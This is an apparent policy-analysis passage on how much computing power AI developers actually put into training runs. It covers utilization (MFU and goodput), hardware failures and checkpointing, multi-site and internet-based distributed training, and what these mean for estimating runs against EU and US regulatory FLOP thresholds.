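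MiniMax's figure is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. This is a lower limit, because the researchers couldn't also remove the cost of the experiments behind those models. The utilization assumed for reinforcement learning is also inconsistent, at 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Moving from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second would roughly triple the estimated cost of that stage.

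These figures are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs took 10% of the money at 30% utilization and everything else ran at 15%, final runs would account for 18% of the operations. Their share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending in the table, though still a minority.

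Combining OpenAI's even split in 2025 with its 9.6% from the year before suggests that roughly 5% of its computing budget goes to final runs. Assuming that the entire fleet was training one model would therefore overstate the computing power usually used for a final run about twentyfold. A company as big as OpenAI could still pass the American threshold with that share. Five percent of its fleet is 87,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform about 2.7×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization.

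How a developer divides its chips matters much more if the developer is smaller. If one with 100,000 H100-equivalents divided them as OpenAI does, it would put about 1.5×10^25 FLOP into final runs in 90 days, just above the European threshold. If it used all 100,000 for one run in the same period, it would reach 3×10^26 FLOP, three times the American threshold.

Developers also differ in how many experiments they need. A company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work at scale, whereas a follower can read its papers, imitate its models or train on their output. Denain and Wu note that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, which could help explain why it spent a larger share on final runs. But Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to test it. All of MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million, which would pay for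 about 7,400 GPUs for 90 days at $2 per GPU-hour. If an estimate of the chips needed to produce a model includes all of the leader's experiments, it may be far too high for an imitator.

### Switching the whole fleet to one run

Defenders of chip counts can reply that current use doesn't matter, because a developer that uses 5% of its computing power for final training runs this year could use all of it for one run next year. They can add that a government worried about the worst case should therefore count every chip. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on which chips the developer would have to reassign.

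Taking chips away from customers is expensive. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If it had switched off Claude for that quarter to train a model, it would have lost most of that revenue and still had to pay for the chips. With a third of its computing power serving customers and two thirds doing research, the switch would have increased the computing power for research by only half.

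Stopping experiments is far less disruptive because no customer would notice. If final runs normally take a tenth of the research budget, a developer could give one run about ten times the usual resources. The developer would lose research, though, and might commit an enormous run to a design it hasn't tested properly. A commercial developer would be reluctant to do this for long, but a developer in a race or under orders from its government might accept it.

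An owner that rents out its chips would have to break contracts or wait for them to end before it could use the chips itself. If SpaceX took back everything it has leased to Anthropic for a 90-day training run, it would lose about $9.3 billion in rent. Google could in principle take chips from both its cloud customers and its recommender systems, which would more than double what DeepMind has. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers, which are also its competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

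Chips could be reassigned quickly. Anthropic already has software that distributes its work among Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips at several cloud companies, so it routinely moves jobs between them. Anthropic says a whole data center could change users within a month. Taking back leased chips under a contract like SpaceX's takes 90 days once the initial period is over, though a government with authority over the site might not wait that long.

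Some chips are harder for a developer to reassign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude on their own cloud services, and Epoch AI estimates that this used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Anthropic pays for those chips but may not be able to move them to research. Even a developer that controls all its chips may not be able to use them together to train one model. SpaceX reportedly had this problem when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites.

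## Utilization and failures during training

Even if a developer uses all of its chips for one training run, the run uses only part of their peak throughput. Chips wait for data and for each other, and a hardware failure can stop the whole run. Engineers track these losses with two measures. *Model FLOP utilization* (MFU) is the share of peak throughput that goes into the model's own arithmetic while training is running. *Goodput* is the share of a run's elapsed time spent on steps that contribute to the final model.

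### What MFU measures

> MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

A token is a word or part of a word. Developers usually calculate the FLOP per token by multiplying the number of weights that process each token by six, because each weight takes two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this rule to Beam, a language model with 501 billion weights. Beam is a *mixture of experts*, a network that sends each token to only a few of its parts, so only 23.4 billion weights process each token, which takes about 1.4×10^11 FLOP. A GPU that processes 3,400 tokens a second performs 4.8×10^14 useful operations per second, or 21% of the 2.25×10^15 that Reflection takes as its chips' peak.

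Monitoring tools also report "GPU utilization", the share of time during which a chip was running any program. A chip waiting for its memory counts as busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that GPU utilization can therefore stay high while MFU falls. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a Korean cluster with 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, found GPU utilization above 99% during stable training. A regulator could learn from that figure that the chips were busy, but not how much arithmetic they did.

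MFU depends on which peak speed is used to calculate it. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of 4-bit training by the GPU's 16-bit peak, and by that measure utilization can exceed 100%. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), Nvidia engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues describe a run on 6,144 GPUs that switched between a mixture of precisions and 16-bit arithmetic alone. Training speed was about the same either way, but MFU was higher in the 16-bit periods because the 16-bit peak is lower. H100-equivalents compare chips by 8-bit speed, so an MFU based on the 16-bit peak has to be converted before it is applied to them. For example, an MFU of 40% against an H100's 16-bit peak is 20% of its 8-bit peak.

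Developers' own utilization figures can also be wrong. At Nvidia, software reported an MFU of 54% for a 288-GPU job, which made the job look like one of the best in the fleet, but counters on the chips measured 26%. The software had overestimated the arithmetic in an unusual mixture-of-experts design by a factor of about three. After a correction, it reported 18%.

### Where the rest of the peak goes

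An H100 can't sustain its advertised peak under heavy load, because it slows down to limit its power and temperature. When Pedersen and colleagues ran only large 16-bit matrix multiplications on an H100, its clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, while the advertised peak assumes 1,830 megahertz. At the lower speed, even a perfect program would have reached only 74% of the peak.

Communication between chips also lowers utilization. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split each layer across a group of chips, which have to combine their partial results before they can move on. Several such groups work on different data, and after each batch they have to combine their adjustments to the weights. How long these exchanges take depends heavily on the interconnect. Engineers try to send the data while the chips are calculating, but this overlap is easy to disrupt. At Reflection, one routine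 took up so much of each GPU that communication had to wait, and replacing it shortened each training step by 10%.

Engineers often also divide the layers among groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line. The later stations are idle at the start of each batch, and the earlier ones are idle at the end. If there are *p* stations and the batch consists of *m* pieces, each station works for *m* of the *m* + *p* − 1 time slots. With 8 stations and 32 pieces, the chips are busy 82% of the time. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) explains why this gets worse in larger clusters. Very large batches make the model less accurate, so a developer who doubles the number of assembly lines has to give each one half as many pieces. With 16 pieces, the chips are busy only 70% of the time.

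Memory causes losses too, because the arithmetic units often have to wait for data. Developers may also run short of memory for the intermediate results needed later to adjust the weights. They can discard these results and recalculate them, but MFU doesn't count the repeated work. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the arithmetic from six operations per weight to eight, so MFU excludes a quarter of the chip's arithmetic. Reflection avoided this recalculation in pre-training but needed it throughout its long-context reinforcement learning.

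Simple mistakes can lower utilization. In one Nvidia robotics lab, a debugging option left on in the shared code made 256 H100s exchange extra messages over a slow channel at every step. Utilization rose 2.5-fold when the team removed it.

### Reported utilization

Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s. The 40% in the baseline calculation is typical of the large runs that developers described between 2022 and 2024. Newer figures vary much more:

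| Training | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% of the 16-bit peak |
| BlueLM, 2025 | up to 2,048 GPUs | 45% |
| 608 Nvidia research jobs, 2025 | 8 to 5,888 H100s each | 25% on average |
| EngGPT2 pre-training, 2026 | A100s | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Beam pre-training, 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% when running steadily, 18% on average |

Meta trained Llama 4 with 8-bit arithmetic, so its utilization figure would be about half as high if measured against the 8-bit peak. The BlueLM figure comes from vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) and is for a model with only 2.9 billion weights, which is much easier to spread over chips than a frontier model.

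Cluster size doesn't explain the spread. In Nvidia's sample, jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, those on 1,536 averaged 12%, and those on 5,888 averaged 14%. Model design probably matters more. A mixture of experts like Beam does little arithmetic relative to the number of weights it stores and the amount of data its chips exchange. The older, higher figures may also overstate typical MFU, since a developer with a poor MFU has little reason to publish it.

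MFU also falls in the later stages of training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 14% for training on long documents and 8% for a further stage on 64 GPUs. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on sequences of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% at 512,000.

Denain and Wu give a lower utilization range for reinforcement learning (5% to 20%) than for pre-training because the model spends much of reinforcement learning generating attempts. In Beam's case, Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the job's resources went to generating attempts rather than adjusting the weights.

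### One run and a whole fleet

The Information reports that xAI's MFU was around 11% over several weeks, according to a person who saw the figure in an internal memo. The company had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival told the publication that most of xAI's competitors have trouble getting past 40%, but that 11% was appallingly low.

Average utilization across a fleet should be lower than utilization in a single large run, because the average includes experiments and the pauses while researchers study the results. If half of a company's chips are idle and the other half run at 22%, the average is 11%. The memo therefore doesn't show that xAI would get only 11% from a carefully prepared run. But an outsider who assumed 40% would have overestimated the arithmetic done by the whole fleet by a factor of 3.6.

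Nvidia's own clusters did better, but not by much. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of large internal clusters and found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35% to 50% they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU, so Nvidia didn't know the average for the rest.

The difference between 40% and 11% can decide whether a cluster crosses a legal threshold. The cluster test in Executive Order 14110 was 10^20 operations per second. In 90 days, a cluster with that peak performs

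10^20 × 7.8×10^6 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP

at 40% utilization, three times the American threshold of 10^26. At 11% it performs 8.6×10^25 and stays below. The cluster reaches the threshold in 90 days if its utilization is at least 12.9%. Low utilization only delays it, though: at 11%, the owner could reach 10^26 by letting the run go on for another 15 days.

### Why failures grow with the cluster

In ordinary training, all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next. If one chip or cable fails, the others wait, and the software usually has to restart the whole job. The more parts there are, the more often this happens:

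> time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one part ÷ number of parts

Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite an estimate of how often the links between GPUs and network switches fail. If each link fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links has a failure about every 26 minutes. With 1,000 links, the interval would be almost two days. The calculation assumes that links fail independently and at a constant rate, but in practice links often fail together, for instance when a power fault takes down several racks.

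The best-known record comes from Llama 3. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every three hours. About 78% of them were hardware failures. Several newer records allow a comparison, including two from Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*:

| Training | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-years per interruption |
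|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup's cluster, 2025 | 480 | 56 hours | 3.1 |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 3.3 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Meta at 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

The last column multiplies the number of GPUs by the interval. This product varies only about threefold, while the interval varies almost 190-fold, so most of the difference in interval comes from cluster size. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lablup counted runs that ended abnormally, Reflection counted recoveries, and the figure for the 32,000-GPU job assumes eight GPUs per server. Bigger clusters can still be interrupted more often than their size alone would suggest. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 100,000 GPUs would have an interruption every 50 minutes, rather than the reported 18.

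A failed GPU can also idle working ones. In the design that Arfeen and colleagues study, groups of 64 GPUs share each layer, and a group can't work if one GPU is missing. In a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, 32 scattered failures (0.1% of the chips) are enough to idle about 2,000 GPUs, or 6% of the cluster.

Developers keep spare accelerators in case others fail, and an inventory would count the spares too. Reflection trained Beam on only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and gave the others lower-priority work until it needed them. The 6,144 GPUs in the run therefore occupied 96 racks containing 6,912 GPUs. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers, and 60 of them trained the model.

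Some parts slow down instead of failing, which is harder to detect because it may not trigger an error. One slow server delays all the others. Lablup cites a study of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs suffered such slowdowns and took 35% longer on average. In Lablup's own cluster, three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a training job, often because they suspected it was slow.

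### How often to save

Training software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to continue, so that it doesn't have to start over after a failure. Checkpoints are large. One for Beam's pre-training took up 7.7 terabytes, and Reflection saved one every 250 steps.

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means losing more work in each failure. Suppose that a save holds up training for a time δ, that the interval between saves is *T*, and that failures come every *M* on average. Saving then takes up a share δ/*T* of the time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys *T*/2 of work, which is a share *T*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives the Young/Daly formula:

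> best interval = √(2 × δ × *M*)

In Lablup's cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and runs failed every 56.2 hours. The best interval was therefore

√(2 × 18 s × 202,320 s) ≈ 2,700 s,

or 45 minutes. The operators actually saved every 133.5 minutes in the main stage of pre-training. By the formula, that cost them 2.2% of their time instead of 1.3%. In a small cluster, in other words, even a poorly chosen interval does little harm.

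The same calculation gives a much larger loss for 100,000 GPUs. If failures come every 18 minutes and a save still takes 18 seconds, the best interval between saves is just over three minutes, and saving and repeating lost work together take 18% of the time. Developers can reduce this loss by saving in the background. Reflection's software copies the data out of the GPUs while training continues, so a save hardly delays the run and can happen as often as the storage system allows.

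The formula also leaves out restart time, which was longer at Lablup than the training time lost. A failure destroyed about an hour of training on average. Loading the checkpoint and data then took a median of 31 minutes, and the whole interruption lasted a median of 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand. Automatic restarts reduced this to 1.9 hours in the four cases where they worked, but another eight series of automatic attempts failed, including one of 30 consecutive tries. Some long delays weren't caused by broken chips. After a hardware replacement, for example, there weren't enough servers to start the job because nobody had renewed the GPU software licences.

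### Goodput in practice

Beam's pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, with a goodput of 77.0%. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the roughly five days lost; excluding that time, goodput would have been about 83%. The job also had to recover 103 times, and the median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, or roughly 17 hours in total. Most of the remaining time, roughly two and a half days, probably went on repeating steps since the last checkpoint and on a few much longer outages.

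The causes ranged from power faults that disabled the entire fleet to login credentials that expired mid-run. Many of the problems were fixable. For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection restarted the job with better fault detection, new alert settings and a different checkpoint schedule, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% on the same chips.

vivo AI Lab, part of a Chinese phone maker, claims 99% "effective training uptime" on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. It also describes a run on 2,048 GPUs that lasted 139 hours without any interruption. At Llama 3's failure rate per GPU, a run of that size and length would have had five or six interruptions, and the chance of having none would be under 1%. The smaller cluster therefore isn't the whole explanation. The lab says it left out machines that had failed before, even if someone had repaired them, and cut its daily hardware failure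 rate from 2% to 0.1%. But it doesn't define effective uptime the way Reflection defines goodput, so the 99% may include steps that the software later had to repeat. The uninterrupted run may also be the lab's best one.

Salpekar and colleagues found that with ordinary training methods, a cluster of around 100,000 GPUs can lose more than half its time to failures. A failure occurs every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to 10, which leaves as little as 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Restarts take longer in larger clusters partly because the GPUs have to reconnect to each other, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95% to 97% of its time training. If MFU stayed the same, a developer who went from 32,000 to 100,000 GPUs would have three times as many chips but would do only about 1.4 times as much training in the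 same time.

To limit the delay from GPU failures, Meta divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others carry on. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. So a company with this software can do nearly twice as much training on 100,000 chips as one without it.

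### Multiplying the losses

Multiplying MFU by goodput gives the last factor in the formula for training compute:

> share of peak that reaches the model = MFU × goodput

For Beam's pre-training, multiplying the average MFU of 18% by the goodput of 77% gives 13.9%. Using the steady MFU of 21% instead would give 16.2%, which is too high. After a restart, Beam's training took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. Reflection counts this slow period as productive time, so it lowers the average MFU but not goodput.

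The number of tokens provides a check. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, which at six operations per active weight takes

6 × 2.34×10^10 × 2.38×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

Running at peak speed, 6,144 GPUs could have performed 2.6×10^25 operations in 21.9 days. Useful training computation was therefore 12.8% of the possible total, close to the 13.9% obtained by multiplying MFU by goodput. Rounding explains part of the difference.

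An outsider who knew the number of GPUs and the dates, and assumed the usual 40% utilization, would have calculated that Beam's pre-training used 1.05×10^25 FLOP. That is just above the European threshold, but the true figure was only a third as large.

Reinforcement learning makes Beam's total training compute harder to estimate. It used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks, enough for 5.7×10^25 FLOP at peak. At 5% utilization, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range, it would bring the total to about 6×10^24 FLOP. At 20%, the same chips running for the same number of days would bring it to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold.

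## When separate chips can train one model

Chips can train a model together only if they exchange data quickly enough. The formula for training compute counts every chip, whether or not the chips can exchange data that quickly. How much data they need to exchange depends on how engineers divide the work, and large runs usually combine three methods of dividing it.

In *data parallelism*, each group of chips gets a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups average their *gradients*, the numbers used to adjust each weight, so the copies stay identical.

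*Pipeline parallelism* divides a model's layers among groups of chips. Each group sends its results only to the groups holding adjacent layers, but it has to do so for every piece of the batch.

*Tensor parallelism* splits individual layers across chips. The chips have to combine their partial results in every layer, so they need the fastest links. Arfeen and colleagues explain that engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of GPUs that share Nvidia's fastest connections, which means 8 in older servers and up to 72 in newer racks.

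The size of these groups matters more as the cluster grows. Arfeen and colleagues compared groups of 8 and 32 GPUs for a model with 480 billion weights. With 8,000 GPUs in total, the larger groups made little difference. With 32,000, each GPU did about 28% more work in a group of 32 than in a group of 8.

### Sending 800 gigabytes

Take a model with 400 billion weights. It has one gradient per weight, and at 2 bytes each they come to 800 gigabytes, or 6,400 gigabits. The time needed to send them once depends on the link:

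| Link | Speed | Time for 800 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a B200 server | about 7,200 Gbit/s per chip | 0.9 seconds |
| Between servers in a building | 400 Gbit/s | 16 seconds |
| Slower data center link | 100 Gbit/s | 64 seconds |
| Business internet connection | 10 Gbit/s | 11 minutes |
| Slower internet connection | 1 Gbit/s | 6,400 seconds (1 hour 47 minutes) |
| Typical home upload | 0.06 Gbit/s | 30 hours |

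A training step is much shorter than most of these times. If each batch has 16 million tokens and the developer uses 16,384 H100s at 40% utilization, a step takes

6 × 4×10^11 × 1.6×10^7 ÷ (16,384 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.40) ≈ 5.9 seconds.

Now suppose half of the chips are in another city, and a single 100 Gbit/s link (the networking speed named in Executive Order 14110) connects the two sites. If the chips wait for the gradients after every step, each step takes about 70 seconds, and the chips calculate for only 8% of that time. Either site alone could do the same step in 12 seconds, so connecting them makes training about six times slower. Over a 1 Gbit/s link, a step would take almost two hours.

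Inside a building, thousands of links work at once. If 128 GPUs share each copy of the model, each GPU has only 6.25 GB of gradients to send, which takes an eighth of a second at 400 Gbit/s. Averaging the gradients takes about a quarter of a second, and the chips can do much of it while they are still calculating.

A single slow link can undo this advantage. Ferrero and colleagues simulated 16 GPUs with 400 Gbit/s links and cut the speed of one GPU's link by up to 88%. With the usual fixed schedules, the whole exchange slowed to the speed of that link.

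Distance also adds delay, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber. This hardly matters for data parallelism, in which sites exchange gradients once per step. Tensor parallelism needs at least two exchanges per layer for each piece of the batch, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. For a 100-layer model split between sites 1,000 km apart, those exchanges would add at least a second of waiting, even with unlimited bandwidth. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a site and use data parallelism between sites.

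### One company with several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large cloud companies that connect their own clusters and communities that train models over the internet. The cloud companies can solve the bandwidth problem by buying more capacity. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, one pair of optical fibers can carry 51,200 Gbit/s, enough to send the 800 GB in an eighth of a second.

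Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights at two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft is building a network to train models across distant regions.

Epoch AI also analyzed a much more ambitious case, a 10-gigawatt cluster spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion weights, using 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. Each step would take about 5 seconds. If neighboring sites were connected at 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, exchanging the gradients would take less than a quarter of a second and make training at most 5% longer. Laying the 4,800 km of fiber and equipping the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

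The plan depends on very large batches. Extrapolating from smaller models, Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens per batch, whereas the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with at most 63 million. Smaller batches would make each step shorter, so the sites would have to exchange gradients more often. Batch size probably also explains why *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an older Epoch AI analysis, put the limit at about 2×10^28 FLOP. It noted that much larger batches might raise that limit.

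### The mixed chips in Colossus 1

Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that SpaceX leased to Anthropic, is often cited as proof that chips may not be able to train a model together even when they are in one place. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the site "couldn't be used to train Grok", SpaceXAI's model. The article relies on a report from Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which counted about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s. In ordinary training, the GB200s would finish each step first and wait for the others.

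The headline is overstated. The article says the company had moved its training to Colossus 2, and Willison quotes Elon Musk saying the same. This implies that the company used to train models at Colossus 1. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called Colossus 1 the largest single working cluster outside Google. The Bloomberg report that Constantin relays claims only that the site wasn't uniform enough to be part of a larger training cluster.

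Waiting for slower chips would also waste much less computing capacity than the article suggests. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so about nine tenths of the chips were equally fast. If a GB200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, the site has the capacity of 250,000 H100s. If every chip got the same amount of work, the cluster would perform like 220,000 H100s, a loss of 12%. With the 30,000 GB200s that Ontiveros and colleagues counted, the loss would be 16%. Engineers could reduce the loss by giving the faster chips more work or leaving them out.

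Tom's Hardware blames Colossus 1's mixture of chips for its 11% utilization, but that figure appears to be the fleet-wide average from the xAI memo. The mixture can't explain a figure that low, though the site may have had other problems, such as a poor network or unreliable parts. Even at 11%, its 200,000 H100s and H200s could perform 1.7×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the American threshold. The site may have been a poor choice for SpaceX's next model, but it could still support a very large training run.

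### Exchanging data less often

So far, the sites have exchanged gradients after every step. *DiLoCo*, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train on its own for longer:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for a set number of steps.
3. Each site sends the total change in its weights.
4. Software averages the changes, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the new weights back.

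This isn't mathematically the same as ordinary training, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the researchers could wait up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

In the 400-billion-weight example, 500 steps take 49 minutes, but sending 800 GB at 1 Gbit/s still takes 107 minutes. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, uses 4 bits for each number instead of 16 and sends parts of the model while training continues. The transfer then takes 27 minutes, well within the 49 minutes between exchanges. On paper, a link that was a thousand times too slow is now fast enough, although nobody has publicly shown that the method works for a model of this size.

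Long-distance fiber is much faster than this requires. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000 km fiber link on which a single wavelength of light carried 158 billion numbers a second at 5 bits each. At that rate, sending an update for the 400-billion-weight model would take 2.5 seconds. Reddy chose 5 bits after tests on a network with only 22,000 weights, so a large language model may need a different precision.

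The original DiLoCo still makes sites wait for each other when they exchange updates. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes this exchange as "brittle to stragglers" and proposes a partial fix. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a central program merge whatever updates have arrived while the sites keep training. In its tests, models with up to 9 billion weights did about as well as models trained in the ordinary way.

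The Google team also mixed two generations of TPU in one run. The slowest groups of chips were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation. The cluster did useful work 84% of the time when every group had to wait for the others and 100% of the time when they didn't, with about the same test scores. The model had only 2 billion weights, but the result suggests that software can handle a mixture of chips like the one in Colossus 1.

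ChinaTalk warns that slow links can make training fail altogether, because updates arrive late and pull the model in different directions. In ordinary training the software waits for every update, so a slow link slows training but doesn't destabilize the model. Late updates are a risk for methods that don't wait, but Google's tests didn't show this failure. Compressing the updates too far did cause problems. The model's prediction error rose by 0.09% with 4 bits per number, but by 32% with 2 bits.

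Using more sites may also waste computation. Epoch AI calculates from an earlier Google study that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one site to produce an equally good model. The newer Google results show no clear penalty for eight groups of chips and a slight one for sixteen, but nobody has tested thousands.

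### The largest runs over ordinary connections

The best-documented runs are small compared with those of the leading developers:

| Run | Weights | Chips | Connection | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 112 H100s | internet | training 82% of the time |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | TPUs in four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | about as fast as in one data center |
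| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | internet, 0.5 Gbit/s down and 0.11 up | training 94.5% of the time |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes 2 to 5 Gbit/s as achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. In simulations with eight data centers, its method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training. In Google's test, ordinary data parallelism was more than ten times slower than this method when both used the same connections.

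Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest model that strangers have trained together over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed during the run. Each group of chips trained for 20 minutes at a time, then shared its most important changes to the model, compressed 146-fold. It kept what it had not sent and added that to later updates, which helps explain why 2 bits per number were enough here.

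But the reported bandwidth doesn't fit the reported efficiency. Lidin and colleagues say that each exchange took 70 seconds on average. Their compression figures imply that an update is about 2 GB. Uploading one at 0.11 Gbit/s would take 143 seconds, and downloading 19 others at 0.5 Gbit/s would take about ten minutes. The timing would make sense if the connections were about eight times faster, for instance if the limits were in megabytes rather than megabits or applied to each GPU separately. At the stated speeds, the chips would have spent at most two thirds of their time training.

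Covenant-72B is roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023. It scores 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but does worse on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 had almost twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes

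6 × 7.2×10^10 × 1.1×10^12 ≈ 4.8×10^23 FLOP.

That is about a twentieth of the European threshold. If each group had the minimum of 8 chips, the run used the equivalent of just over two of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks at any one time.

### Spreading out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks. A computer that generates attempts needs a copy of the model, but it can work alone and send back only text and scores. It can use weights that are a few steps out of date, so it doesn't have to stop whenever the model changes.

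INTELLECT-2, a 2025 training run by the start-up Prime Intellect, used this approach with more than 800 computers or groups of computers. Those generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the weights. Reflection used about the same split for Beam. With this split, the central cluster might contain only a fifth of the total computing power.

INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model with 32 billion weights, so it doesn't show that a scattered network can train a model from scratch. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a conventional cluster. But as reinforcement learning takes up more of training, the size of a developer's largest site becomes a worse guide to what that developer can train.

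### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't prevent much larger training runs over the internet. It considers frontier-scale training technically feasible if developers combine existing methods, though many combinations remain untested. Finding enough chips is harder. In December 2025, the largest active network had a throughput of about 9×10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 1/300 that of a leading AI data center.

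To estimate how big such a network could get, Epoch AI looked at two precedents. Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing time to simulate proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At full utilization, that would be about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, but at 30% utilization the total would be 6×10^24, below the European threshold. The Bitcoin network is a more generous comparison. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI cluster capable of 3×10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin miners get paid, and an AI network would need a similar incentive to attract that much hardware.

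The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI thinks this growth could last another three to six years, but doubts that internet training will catch up this decade. If Covenant-72B's successors kept to the trend, one would pass 10^25 FLOP in about spring 2027. They may not, since Covenant-72B was no larger than the top of the range Epoch AI had given for earlier runs.

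### What to count

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, with about 300,000 in each of the largest data centers. Most of the 98% outside any one of these data centers belongs to different owners, is busy with other work, or has no suitable connection, so a count of all chips greatly overstates what they could do together in one training run.

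Counting only the largest cluster can instead underestimate what an owner can train, especially if the owner is a big company. A company with three sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and enough fiber between them, may be able to train almost as large a model as it could with all 300,000 in one place. The same may be true of ChinaTalk's imaginary country, whose best chips are scattered over several sites. For these owners, the connections between sites can matter more than the number of chips in any one building.

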